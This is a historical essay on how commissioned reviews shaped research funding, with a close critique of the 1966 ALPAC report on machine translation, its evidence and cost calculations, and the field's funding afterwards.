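# Commissioned reviews that redirected technology fields, from machine translation to AI safety

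## How a commissioned review can redirect a field

A commissioned review is a report on a research field or on research policy, written by outsiders or advisers at the request of a body that can act on it. A government usually orders one because it already funds the field and doubts that it should, or because someone wants it to start. The report takes effect only through a lever, meaning a decision that puts its verdict into practice: a budget line, a law, a transfer of funds between public bodies, or a grant committee's vote.

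The best-known cases date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and only some are reports on a technology. An American committee reported on machine translation in 1966, the mathematician James Lighthill on artificial intelligence in Britain in 1973, and two groups, one British and one American, on advanced computing in 1982. Project Hindsight, a Pentagon study of the 1960s, traced the origins of the ideas in the Pentagon's weapons. Lord Rothschild's 1971 report covered how the British government should organise the research it paid for. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 was a law by which the US Congress required research on the Pentagon's budget to bear on a military function. Later developments can show that a forecast about a technology was wrong, but a rule about who pays for research can only be judged by whether its effects are good or bad.

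### Who paid for research after 1945

Before the Second World War, American universities funded their research mostly through private donors, foundations, state legislatures and student fees. Many scientists did not want federal money because they feared it would bring federal control, as Stokes recounts in *Completing the Bush Model*. The war ended that reluctance. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, spent nearly half a billion dollars and signed 2,300 contracts with 321 companies and 142 universities and non-profit organisations, according to Blevins (2020) in *NSF and postwar US science*.

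Bush wanted a single civilian foundation to carry this on in peacetime, funding medical and military research as well as basic science. Congress and President Truman took until 1950 to agree on the terms and create the National Science Foundation (NSF), and in those five years other bodies took over most of the work. The new Atomic Energy Commission took charge of nuclear research, the Navy set up an Office of Naval Research, and the National Institutes of Health began to give large grants to outside medical researchers. All of these are mission agencies, government bodies that fund research to serve a task of their own. The NSF's only task was to support science and science education. By Blevins's figures, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 per cent of the $1 billion federal research and development budget in 1949–50. Congress gave the NSF $225,000 for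 its first year, though Bush had proposed starting with $33.5 million. The foundation's own historian, Mazuzan, records $3.5 million for the following year in *The National Science Foundation*.

The NSF became a large funder only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Its appropriation rose from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to $134 million in fiscal 1959, and to nearly $500 million by 1968.

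Scientists funded by mission agencies often had a good deal of freedom. The Office of Naval Research paid for unclassified work with little bearing on ships and let researchers publish openly. In 1948 a reporter for *Fortune* found that it had funded the work behind 80 per cent of the papers at a meeting of the American Physical Society, Stokes notes. But the agency could change its mind without an outside committee. By 1949 Whirlwind, an early digital computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used nearly 65 per cent of the naval office's mathematics budget. For 1951 the office planned to cut the project's funding from $1.15 million to $250,000, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The project survived, and its technology went into SAGE, an air-defence system.

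The British government also funded research through two channels, its ministries and its research councils, which are public bodies that distribute government money with some independence from ministers. Historians of British science policy long concentrated on the councils. Edgerton (2020), in *What has British science policy really been*, argues that this gives a false picture of the policy as a whole. Ministries paid for most government research and ran the biggest programmes, in aviation, electronics and nuclear power. The councils' money went largely to academic work, so their decisions affected university scientists most.

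By 1971 there were five councils, for agriculture, medicine, the natural environment, the social sciences, and science and engineering. Margaret Thatcher, then the minister responsible for them, told a committee of MPs how they worked (Thatcher 1971, *HC Select Committee (Science and Technology)*). She appointed the chairmen and most of the members, and she set each council's grant on the advice of a panel drawn from universities, industry and research. The councils then chose their own projects. Ministers had the power to direct them, but as far as she knew none had ever used it. Meanwhile, real growth in the science budget had fallen from about 12 per cent in 1966–67 to just over 4 per cent.

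Defenders of the councils' independence often appeal to a "Haldane principle" that scientists, not ministers, should choose what research to fund. They trace it to Lord Haldane's report of 1918. Edgerton, in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, searched parliamentary records, *Nature* and the journal archive JSTOR, and found no such principle before the 1960s, when the Conservative politician Lord Hailsham used it against Labour's new Ministry of Technology. It has returned in later disputes over the councils, including the one over Rothschild.

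### Basic and applied research

Official definitions separate basic from applied research by purpose. Basic research seeks knowledge of the foundations of things with no particular use in view, while applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the US government's science statisticians, includes an example from the White House budget office in which a study of how plant genomes change counts as basic research, but work to optimise the genome of one crop species does not.

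Labelling research basic or applied decides budgets because each kind has its own argument about who should pay. Basic research has no particular user, so the case for it rests on long-run public benefit, and scientists are best placed to choose the projects. Bush (1945), in *Science*, called it "scientific capital" and proposed to leave control of its method and scope to the universities. Applied research has a user who can say what is wanted, judge the result, and pay for it or stop paying. Moving a project from one category to the other therefore changes who pays for it. Rothschild did this when he classed part of three councils' work as applied and put it under his customer–contractor principle, under which a government department, as customer, orders the research it needs and pays a laboratory, as contractor, to carry it out. The Mansfield Amendment instead put pressure on basic research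 that a military agency had been funding.

The line between pure and applied research is a poor one because it depends on purpose, so the same laboratory work can fall on either side according to who describes it and to whom. In 1971 Thatcher's department listed among its concerns that pure research, applied research and development "merge one into the other". Stokes has a more basic objection, that seeking understanding and seeking a use are not opposites. Louis Pasteur worked out the microbiology of disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and he did it to save silkworms, cattle, milk and wine. Stokes therefore asks separately whether a project seeks fundamental understanding and whether it is meant to be useful. Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought only understanding and Thomas Edison's on electric light only a use, but Pasteur's sought both, so a reviewer who must label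 research either pure or applied will misclassify it.

In Stokes's account, the division between basic and applied research lasted because it suited both scientists and officials. Scientists wanted federal money without federal control, and the idea that practical aims would spoil basic research gave officials a good reason to keep their distance. Stokes also finds in Bush's report the claim that basic research sets the pace for technology. Later writers turned this into the "linear model" of innovation, in which basic research comes first, followed by applied research, then development and production. Edgerton denies that the model is in Bush, or that any serious analyst held it. Bush's summary supports Stokes here, since he wrote that new products rest on new principles which "in turn result from basic scientific research". Edgerton is on firmer ground about spending, because most of the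 money went to large projects that developed existing techniques for military and industrial users.

### From commission to lever

The machine translation review of 1966 and Bush's report of 1945 went through the same steps with very different results.

First, a body commissions the review. In machine translation, this was the research's own funders. By 1964 the Defense Department, the NSF and the Central Intelligence Agency had spent years paying for attempts to translate languages by computer, and they had formed a joint group to coordinate the work, as Hutchins (1996) describes in *ALPAC*. The NSF's director, Leland Haworth, then asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences, Frederick Seitz, for advice on behalf of all three, according to Nelson (1967) in *Science*. President Roosevelt commissioned Bush, though the initiative was partly Bush's own. Mazuzan writes that Bush "maneuvered"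 to have the president ask him, to counter a senator's bill for a science agency under closer political control.

The wording of a review's question can exclude subjects. The three agencies asked what to do about mechanical translation. Roosevelt asked Bush four questions, about releasing wartime knowledge, fighting disease, aiding research and finding young talent. Bush took "science" in the president's letter to mean the natural sciences and left out the social sciences. The 1950 law that created the NSF covered them only as "other sciences", and the NSF did not give them their own office until 1958.

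The next step is to choose the members and the evidence. Seitz formed a committee under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and it worked for about two years. Reviewers can take testimony, order tests, compare costs or rely on their own reading, and this choice largely determines what they can find. Bush used four advisory committees and printed their reports as appendices, but the conclusions were his own. One committee, under the president of Johns Hopkins University, wanted a long-term endowment for the new foundation so that it would not depend on the yearly budget, but Bush dropped the idea.

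The review's conclusions go to the commissioner, sometimes after a further check. A second Academy committee reviewed Pierce's text before its release, as the letters at the front of ALPAC (1966) show. The conclusions then have to be put into effect. The agencies that received Pierce's report could do this by declining to renew grants, while Bush needed an act of Congress. He had arranged for a senator to introduce a bill on the day the White House released his report, but Truman vetoed a version of it in 1947 because the foundation's director would not have answered to the president. The agency created in 1950 had a much narrower remit than Bush had planned.

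### Four judgments

Reviewers of a field can answer four separate questions, but they often fail to distinguish them: how good the work is now, what it will achieve, whether anyone needs it, and who should pay for it.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made an early attempt to sort out such questions. *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964) argues that governments would soon have to choose between fields as different as oceanography and high-energy physics, with no common scale for comparing them. Weinberg proposed two criteria from inside a field, whether it is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent, and three from outside it, its technological, scientific and social merit. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* sets out these criteria. Competence corresponds roughly to the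 first of the four questions, readiness to the second, and the outside merits to the third. The fourth does not arise for Weinberg because he was comparing fields that governments already funded.

Each question needs different evidence. Specialists can assess present quality by testing the systems or reading the papers. Reviewers can assess need by asking users and adding up what they now spend. A forecast can rest only on the trend so far and an opinion about the obstacles, so it is the judgment most likely to be wrong. It is also the one most likely to attract a minister's attention. Who should pay is partly a political question, and expertise in the field gives no special authority on it.

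A reviewer can be right that a technology is many years from producing products and wrong to conclude that the government should stop funding it. The National Research Council gives the example of virtual reality. After Ivan Sutherland's defence-funded work at Harvard, General Electric and a handful of other firms started their own programmes and soon saw, correctly, that products were many years away. Federal agencies kept funding university groups, and the graphics methods they developed later found wide use in medicine, engineering and films. Slow returns were a good reason for a company to leave the field but, if anything, a reason for the government to stay, since no company would do the work in its place.

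### Why influence is hard to prove

A report redirected a field only if the field would have taken a different direction without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

The first problem is selection, because officials seldom order a thorough review of a field they are satisfied with. Fields under review are therefore more likely than others to lose money, whatever the reviewers write. Machine translation is the standard example. Hutchins credits the 1966 report with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years. Nelson, writing within months of the report's publication, treated both the report and the committee's creation two years earlier as steps in the decline of the field's reputation. If funders set up the committee because they already doubted the field, some of the later cuts were due to that doubt rather than to the report.

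A report may also justify what a government is already doing. *Rothschild reversed*, a history of the British reforms, opens by calling them a pivotal moment in twentieth-century science policy. Edgerton points to the government's 1972 response, in which ministers said that most of its applied research already ran on customer–contractor lines. He says the change affected less than 20 per cent of the councils' total spending. Both accounts can be true if the reforms mattered greatly to some councils but little to the system as a whole. Edgerton himself allows that they were important for agricultural research.

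The order of events can also mislead when a recommendation comes before the funding it called for. In June 1957 an NSF report to the budget office recommended that the government help universities pay for research laboratories. Sputnik was launched four months later, and the money followed. Mazuzan concludes that Sputnik only made the government act sooner on what the foundation had already recommended, but the dates also fit the possibility that the government would have ignored the recommendation without Sputnik. Similarly, Stokes thinks Bush's ideas on basic research would have drawn little notice if his plan for one big foundation had succeeded. When the plan failed, scientists needed some other protection from federal control, and they adopted Bush's ideas because those ideas provided it.

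It is even harder to judge whether a review's verdict was right, because research results can take decades to reach a product and may depend on advances elsewhere. The National Research Council says the benefits of federal research funding are difficult, if not impossible, to quantify.

Budgets from the years before a report help establish its effect by showing whether funding was already falling. Officials' letters and minutes can show what they had decided before the reviewers met. A country without such a report is a useful but imperfect comparison, because a report can have influence abroad. Hutchins holds that the 1966 report persuaded the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless, and foreign officials could read it too.

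## The 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation

In the early 1960s, American work on machine translation (MT) mostly meant translating Russian scientific writing into English. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSF paid for this work, and in October 1963 they turned to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee under Pierce. Both the committee and its report are known as ALPAC. The report, *Language and Machines* (1966), has 34 pages of argument and 20 appendices. The appendices contain most of the evidence, some of which is weaker than the argument based on it.

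### The committee and its question

The committee first met in April 1964, with $59,000 from the three agencies. Pierce directed communications research at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The other members were John Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard; Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology; David Hays of the RAND Corporation; Anthony Oettinger, also of Harvard; and Charles Hockett, a linguist at Cornell. Hockett resigned in December 1964, and another linguist, Eric Hamp of Chicago, joined two months later. The Harvard Crimson's *Carroll and Oettinger Named to Work* (1964) lists Oettinger as professor of linguistics and applied mathematics.

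None of the committee's members was still building a translation system. Oettinger had spent 15 years on the machine translation of Russian, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023), after the computing pioneer Howard Aiken handed him a memorandum on the problem and told him to solve it. Hays had also worked on machine translation. Hutchins writes that both men had become disillusioned with its progress before the committee met. Former practitioners know a field's difficulties, but those who left in disappointment are also more likely than others to expect little from it.

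Active researchers appeared only as witnesses. The committee heard 17 people in four sessions between June 1964 and March 1965, including MT researchers from the University of Texas and the companies Bunker-Ramo and Itek, three men from IBM, the president of the American Translators Association and several officials. Pierce finished a draft on 4 May 1965, less than seven weeks after the last session.

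In the preface, the committee named two grounds on which an agency could support such work. It could be research in an intellectually challenging field broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or research and development with a clear promise of cutting costs soon, performing substantially better, or meeting an operational need. The committee judged that the agencies had funded most of the work on the second ground, so it studied "the whole translation problem", including translation by people.

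Much of the verdict follows from the committee's choice to judge machine translation (MT) on practical rather than scientific grounds. By the practical standard, a project that produces good science can still fail, and so can a working machine if nobody needs more translation. The choice was a reasonable reading of the agencies' motives, since even the NSF's grants came from its Office of Science Information Services, which also paid for English editions of Soviet journals. Hutchins says the committee rejected the scientific grounds. It did so for MT, but it later used the same grounds to defend research on language.

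### Whether anyone needed more translation

The committee estimated that the United States spent about $22 million a year on translation. The federal government accounted for $13 million of this, commercial agencies for $7.5 million and other organisations with their own translators for perhaps $2 million. The total may be too high, because the government's $13 million included $3.6 million paid to commercial agencies, and the committee added the agencies' whole turnover without discussing the overlap. A lower figure would have strengthened its argument that translation was a very small business compared with others in which the government paid for research.

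The committee then checked whether translators were in short supply and found a surplus. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators registered in Washington and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent foreign texts to specialists who translated them at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told a congressional committee that a lack of translators limited their work. Pierce's committee wrote to all 45, and 25 replied. Nine of those clearly said they were short of translators, and seven of the nine blamed a lack of authorised posts.

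Scientists also seemed to have enough to read. In a sample from *Physics Abstracts*, 76 per cent of the papers were in English, and studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own fields in 200 hours or less. Some of the Soviet papers that the government translated were hardly worth translating. American journals refereed a batch of them as if they were submissions, and would have accepted 31 per cent of the articles from a physiology journal and 23 per cent from a biophysics journal, but 76 per cent from a cancer journal.

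The committee concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." It was puzzled by heavy spending on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers. It had less evidence about secret material, but took it as decisive that no intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translation. It had also heard that these organisations had too few analysts to read more translations.

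All this is good evidence that American officials and scientists could buy the translations they wanted at 1964 prices. It shows little about how much translation they would have wanted if machines had made it cheap. The committee had one sign of demand at a lower price. Under a programme that paid for translations abroad with surplus foreign currency, agencies asked for five times as much as the programme could supply. The committee dismissed this, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That is a fair point, but it leaves open how much the same agencies would have bought at half the usual price.

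Hutchins objects that the committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian and overlooked other languages and users, particularly commerce and industry in an expanding world economy. This narrow scope was natural in advice to three American agencies about their own grants, but it mattered because other people took the verdict as a judgment on machine translation in general.

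### The state of the machines

The committee defined machine translation as going from machine-readable text to useful text in another language "without recourse to human translation or editing". By this definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful output in 1962 and had to resort to postediting, in which a human corrects the machine's translation. The result took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. The system at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) in Ohio translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, but it also relied on posteditors. Witnesses from IBM and Bunker-Ramo said they would not advise their companies to start a translation service.

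This definition was strict, because a machine whose output needs correction may still save work. The committee considered that possibility separately, as a question of cost.

To show what unedited output was like, the committee printed four systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. The FTD's system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The Georgetown system, by then installed at a European laboratory in Italy, translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Bunker-Ramo's program printed several alternatives for many words and left the choice to the reader.

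Below these passages the committee printed sentences from a demonstration that Georgetown and IBM had given on 7 January 1954, such as "TNT is produced from coal," and invited readers to notice that they were more readable. They were, but the comparison was unfair. The 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, which it had been built to translate. The newer systems had to translate whatever a Soviet biologist had written, and their developers had no chance to add his vocabulary to the dictionaries. Hutchins calls the comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method, and points out that the committee did not mention that two of the four newer systems were still prototypes.

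In the committee's defence, it labelled the 1954 text "simple, or selected" and rightly concluded that early demonstrations had been deceptively encouraging. But a reader could easily conclude that ten years of work had made machine translation worse, which a comparison between such different tasks cannot show. Pierce wrote the invitation to compare before he had the newer passages. His draft, ALPAC's *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, has only a note in their place: "To be filled in with recent examples of MT".

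The forecast had less evidence behind it than anything else in the report, only the slow progress of the past decade and the views of a few researchers. Victor Yngve, who worked on MT at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most careful of these views. He agreed that unedited output served no useful purpose for the moment. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but it required basic knowledge that nobody had, and it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would find it. The committee thought a quick success very unlikely. It favoured continuing the research "in the name of science", but not in the hope of better practical translation. It added that its attitude might have been different if it had found a pressing need, so its verdict on machine translation depended partly on its survey of the translation market.

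### Carroll's experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and Carroll set out to provide one. The committee printed a short account of his experiment as an appendix. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) gives the full version.

The three agencies had arranged for people and computers to translate a Soviet book on cybernetics, *Mashina i Mysl'* (Machine and Thought), several times. Carroll used six of the translations. One was a published human translation, supposedly a careful one, two were human translations dictated quickly, and three came from computer programs. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all.

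Carroll reasoned that a good translation must be both intelligible and faithful to the original, and that a translation can be one without the other. For intelligibility, raters read each translated sentence on its own and marked it from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters read the original after the translation and marked how much it added to what they had already understood. If it added a great deal, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning. This scale also ran from 1 to 9, with an additional 0 for cases where the translator had supplied information missing from the original. To fix the points on each scale, Carroll had sorted about 200 practice sentences into piles that seemed to him equally far apart, and then written descriptions of the piles.

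Two groups of 18 raters marked the translations. One group knew no Russian. They were Harvard science or mathematics students with very high scores on verbal tests, and they compared the translations with a careful English version that two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages had made for the purpose. The other group read Russian well, most of them as graduate students or teachers of the language, and compared the translations with the Russian text. Every rater marked all 144 sentences in random order, each in only one of the six translations, and timed himself with a stopwatch. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the sentences but not which ones.

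Raters who knew no Russian gave the published human translation an average of 8.30 for intelligibility, and the two dictated human translations 8.21 and 7.36. The machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On this scale, a 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study, but could then be fairly confident of it. Carroll found that every human translation was significantly better than every machine translation. The differences between the top two human translations and between the top two machine translations were small enough to be due to chance. The translations ranked in almost the same order for fidelity. Machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human ones. Raters who knew Russian marked all the translations slightly higher for intelligibility, but took longer.

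Scores for individual sentences did not always follow the averages. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The careful human translator wrote "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which gets the meaning wrong, but the raters who knew no Russian gave it 8.33 for intelligibility. One program's clumsier version, "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", scored 7.00 for intelligibility but received much better marks for fidelity than the human's.

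Carroll's experiment is the strongest evidence in the report. He hid the source of each sentence, used several raters for each, and tested whether the differences could be due to chance. But all the sentences came from one book, and the raters saw them without the context that often helps a reader understand a bad sentence. Carroll also left out sentences with formulas or tables, and those that any of the translators had skipped or left incomplete. He found that machine output was far worse than human translation and lay around the middle of the scale, so it was poor but not gibberish. He did not test whether physicists could learn what they needed from a machine translation of a physics paper.

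The American Institutes for Research, a private research organisation, came closer to testing this in a study that ALPAC summarised. Readers received Russian documents as unedited output from the FTD's machine, as postedited output, or as an ordinary human translation. In physics, readers of the unedited output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. In the earth sciences they were 16 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower, and their comprehension was 25 per cent lower. Postediting reduced the loss of comprehension to 13 per cent in physics but only to 23 per cent in the earth sciences, and readers were still 11 per cent slower in both. Losing a quarter or more of comprehension is serious for anyone who depends on the text, though a reader deciding whether a paper is worth translating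 properly could tolerate it. The committee wrote that most of the unedited output was decipherable but made "slow and painful reading", which fits both studies.

### What each kind of translation cost

The committee took most of its cost figures from a study of the FTD by the consultants Arthur D. Little. It estimated prices and quality as follows.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality, in the committee's view |
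|---|---|---|
| Translators on the FTD's staff | $40 | Good |
| FTD machine translation with postediting | $36 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| JPRS | $21.60 | Fair |
| FTD machine translation without editing | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

In the main text, the committee compared JPRS's price of $16 with the $40, $36 and $33. But the $16 was for 1,000 words of English, and 1,000 Russian words make about 1,350 English ones. The committee noted the different unit in the main text but converted the price, to $21.60, only in an appendix. In another appendix it wrote that JPRS could do the FTD's work for "less than half the price" of the machine, although by its own conversion JPRS's price was 60 per cent of the machine's. JPRS was still clearly cheaper, and the real gap was probably wider, because the machine's $36 left out overheads and equipment costs, while JPRS's price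 included its overheads.

Unedited machine output was far cheaper to produce than human translation but slower to read, so the committee worked out when the extra reading time would cancel the saving. Its formula was S = C_H − C_M − WN(T_M − T_H), where S is the saving per 1,000 words, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay with overheads, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of each kind. With the JPRS price of $21.60 as the human cost and $7.63 as the machine cost, machine translation saved $13.97 before anyone read the text. The committee valued a reader's time at $10 an hour and used reading times of 0.16 hours for machine output and 0.08 for human translation, so each reader added $0.80 to the cost of using the machine. Machine translation therefore cost more overall once a document had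 18 readers. One agency sent out 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations, and with 175 readers the loss would be about $126 per 1,000 words.

This result depends heavily on the reading times. The committee doubled the reading time because Carroll's raters had taken twice as long over machine sentences. But when the American Institutes for Research tested the FTD system, whose costs the formula uses, readers were only 21 per cent slower. The committee also mixed its units again, comparing reading times for 1,000 English words with costs for 1,000 Russian words. With both points corrected, the machine breaks even at roughly 50 to 60 readers, still well below 175, and the formula leaves out the cost of misunderstanding the text. But the 175 were copies, not readers, and in its survey of the market the committee had worried about translations that nobody read. If only a third of the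 copies had a reader, the machine would have come out about even. The committee offered these estimates "with diffidence" and asked for better studies.

The committee ran its own small test of postediting, in which 23 translators each translated one passage of *Mashina i Mysl'* and corrected a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, but postediting cut the output of the four fastest translators by 34 per cent and raised that of the four slowest by 37 per cent. Eight translators found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. In the main text the committee reported that postediting took as long as translation, and then quoted at length a physicist who had found it no quicker than starting afresh and had likened the machine's English to pidgin. Hutchins complains that the committee stressed the negative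 side of an inconclusive study. The complaint is fair, because the test also suggested that machine translation could help slower translators.

The committee's comparison of quality between JPRS and the FTD was weaker still. It asked six science editors and the owner of a translation agency to rank ten translations, five from JPRS and five from the FTD. A first place earned 100 points and a last place 10, and the JPRS translations collected 2,350 points to the FTD's 1,500. In the main text the committee treated this as settled and wondered why the Air Force paid more for its own translations than "superior and prompter" ones from JPRS would cost. Yet Carroll had tested the ranking for the appendix and found that the difference was not statistically significant. One of the five FTD documents was an unedited human draft rather than a machine translation, and nearly every editor put it last.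 Without it, the FTD's average score rises from 300 to 355, against 470 for JPRS. The FTD's documents were also mostly about physics, while those from JPRS dealt with subjects such as agriculture, the building industry and cattle disease.

The committee supported machine aids for human translators on thinner evidence than it had against MT. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text, in the order in which they occurred. In the agency's own experiment, which involved only four translators, they needed on average 66 per cent more time without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. From this and a similar estimate by the European Coal and Steel Community, the committee guessed that such aids might save about half of the translators' time, and rated the quality of the result "excellent". It may well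 have been right about the glossaries, despite the limited evidence.

### The $20 million

The report's most quoted figure is the committee's estimate that the government had spent some $20 million on "machine translation and closely related subjects" over ten years. The appendix lists $19.8 million: $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Pierce's draft had put the total at $15 million.

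Hutchins argues that the United States spent nearer $12–13 million on MT research. The committee's $19.8 million total includes its own $59,000, about $35,000 for conferences, $101,250 for a research group in Cambridge, England, and $1.36 million for language work at the University of Pennsylvania that was not considered directly related to MT even then. These items come to about $1.6 million, so most of Hutchins's correction has to come from the Air Force's $9.6 million, which the committee listed only as yearly totals, without recipients. Hutchins cites evidence that up to two-thirds of that money may have gone into computer equipment. The correction is plausible but depends on that estimate. The committee warned that other totals were possible, since each sponsor had decided for itself what to count as MT research.

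The lower figure only slightly weakens the committee's case, and Hutchins agrees that the return on the money was poor. The committee's comparison is more doubtful. It remarked that $20 million was more than the government spent on translation in a year, but the $20 million covered ten years of research. The research therefore cost about $2 million a year, against $13 million a year for the translations the government bought. Spending at that rate would have been reasonable if the research was likely to cut the translation bill substantially within a few years, so the argument about money depends on the forecast.

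### The recommendations

The committee recommended spending in two areas. One was computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, which it supported on scientific grounds that it had set aside when considering MT. It thought that by far the most important result of the work on MT had been its effect on linguistics. Ten years earlier, most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous, but programs using the grammars of the day had found several possible structures for many of them. Hutchins thinks that few people would now give MT as much credit for the changes in linguistics as the committee did. The committee wanted competent linguists to judge proposals on their scientific worth, regardless of any foreseeable use in translation. It included "experiments in translation" in this area, so it did not propose ending all MT research.

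The other area was the improvement of practical translation, on which the committee gave nine subjects for support:

1. practical ways of evaluating translations;
2. ways of speeding up human translation;
3. the quality and cost of translations from different sources;
4. the use people make of translations, to avoid producing ones that nobody reads;
5. delays in the translation of journals and single documents, and how to remove them;
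6. the speed and cost of different kinds of machine-aided translation;
7. the use in translation of existing machinery for editing and printing;
8. the translation process as a whole;
9. good reference works for translators, including glossaries made for MT.

None of the nine is fully automatic translation. The committee did not recommend a total government budget for them, but said the money should go to realistic, fairly short-range goals.

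The agencies therefore had a clear reason to stop funding MT but only a general reason to start funding linguistics. The Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, which reviewed the text in March 1966, feared that officials who read the report on its own might also end support for computational linguistics. At its request, Pierce wrote a statement of what the field needed, and the committee's chairman, Harvey Brooks, sent it in a letter to the president of the Academy in July. The Academy printed the letter at the front of the report.

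Pierce argued that small experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past", and that useful work needed large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. He put the cost at $600,000 to $700,000 a year for one centre and thought four or five centres were justified. The total of $2.5–3 million a year, preferably from the NSF, did not include any work aimed at immediate practical use. By the committee's estimate, this was more than the three agencies' combined average annual spending on MT and everything related to it. Brooks added that his committee had not weighed the proposal against the NSF's other programmes, so the NSF received no advice on what to cut to pay for it.

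## What happened to machine translation after ALPAC

The American government largely stopped funding machine translation research after ALPAC, but it had begun cutting back several years earlier. The committee's list of grants shows how much funding had already fallen.

### Spending before the report

The list in ALPAC gives the Pentagon's support for MT research by fiscal year, here in thousands of dollars:

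| Fiscal year | Air Force | Navy | Army | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 50 | 225 | 1,202 |
| 1962 | 561 | 75 | 110 | 746 |
| 1963 | 600 | 130 | 175 | 905 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 150 | 230 | 2,425 |
| 1965 | 680 | 150 | 175 | 1,005 |

Air Force support for machine translation fell sharply before the agencies asked the Academy for advice in October 1963. The Air Force spent $1.5 million in 1959 and $1.4 million in 1960, but by 1962 it was spending little more than a third as much. Its support fell again, by two-thirds, between 1964 and 1965, before the committee had reported anything. This later fall matters less because spending in 1964 was unusually high, and the 1965 figure was still higher than those for 1962 and 1963.

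The other two sponsors were also cutting back. The CIA had given Georgetown University's project $1.3 million directly, and its last payment covered the period to 31 March 1963. In the first half of 1964 the NSF made seven awards worth about $1.5 million, not counting its share of the committee's own costs. In the first half of 1965 it made only two, worth $538,000. One went to Wayne State University in Detroit and the other to Victor Yngve, who had moved from MIT to Chicago. The list of awards may be incomplete for 1965, because its last entry is dated 11 June and four of the seven 1964 awards were made later in June.

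The report's publication in November 1966 is a poor dividing line between the periods before and after ALPAC. Pierce sent the final text to the Academy's president in August 1965, so the sponsors could have known its conclusions more than a year before the public did.

### The projects that ended and the users who carried on

Hutchins writes that several projects lost their government funding before the report came out, including those at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962, Georgetown in 1963 and Harvard in 1964. The Harvard date is doubtful, because the NSF gave Harvard $240,500 in June 1964 and the linguist Mark Liberman worked on an MT project there as an undergraduate in 1966. He recalls in Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) that the project ended.

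By early 1967 only a few American institutions still had MT projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Wayne State continued under Harry Josselson until 1972, and Texas under Winfred Lehmann and Rolf Stachowitz until 1975. The Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

The people at Georgetown were furious. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the project there, complained that the committee had never discussed the subject with the project's members and should have looked harder at the places that were using machine translation. He expected freely usable machine translation within four or five years. The places he had in mind included Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran a Georgetown system. François Kertesz, who helped run the laboratory's technical information division, said that 16 to 20 scientists there had regularly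 used unedited translations from Russian for two years and were satisfied with them despite the poor grammar. The translations cost as much as human ones but arrived much sooner.

Twenty satisfied scientists who had chosen to use the service are limited evidence, but the committee collected none of this kind. It had measured how well readers understood machine output and what it cost, but speed mattered more at Oak Ridge, and a physicist who knows the field can often guess what a bad translation means.

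The Air Force also kept paying for Systran, a Russian–English system descended from Georgetown's, though Liberman understands that the money supported development rather than research. Systran's designer, Peter Toma, had left Georgetown in 1962 and set up Computer Concepts. The committee had printed clumsy output from the company's prototype and three other systems to show the state of the art. In 1970 the Air Force put Systran into service at its Foreign Technology Division, replacing the system whose costs the committee had criticised.

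Estimates of how long the slump lasted vary. Hutchins wrote in 1996 that American funding stopped for some twenty years, and Liberman says nearly all government research money disappeared for more than two decades. Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*, says MT research in general slumped for a decade. These estimates are compatible if research recovered in other countries, or with private money, well before the US government resumed funding.

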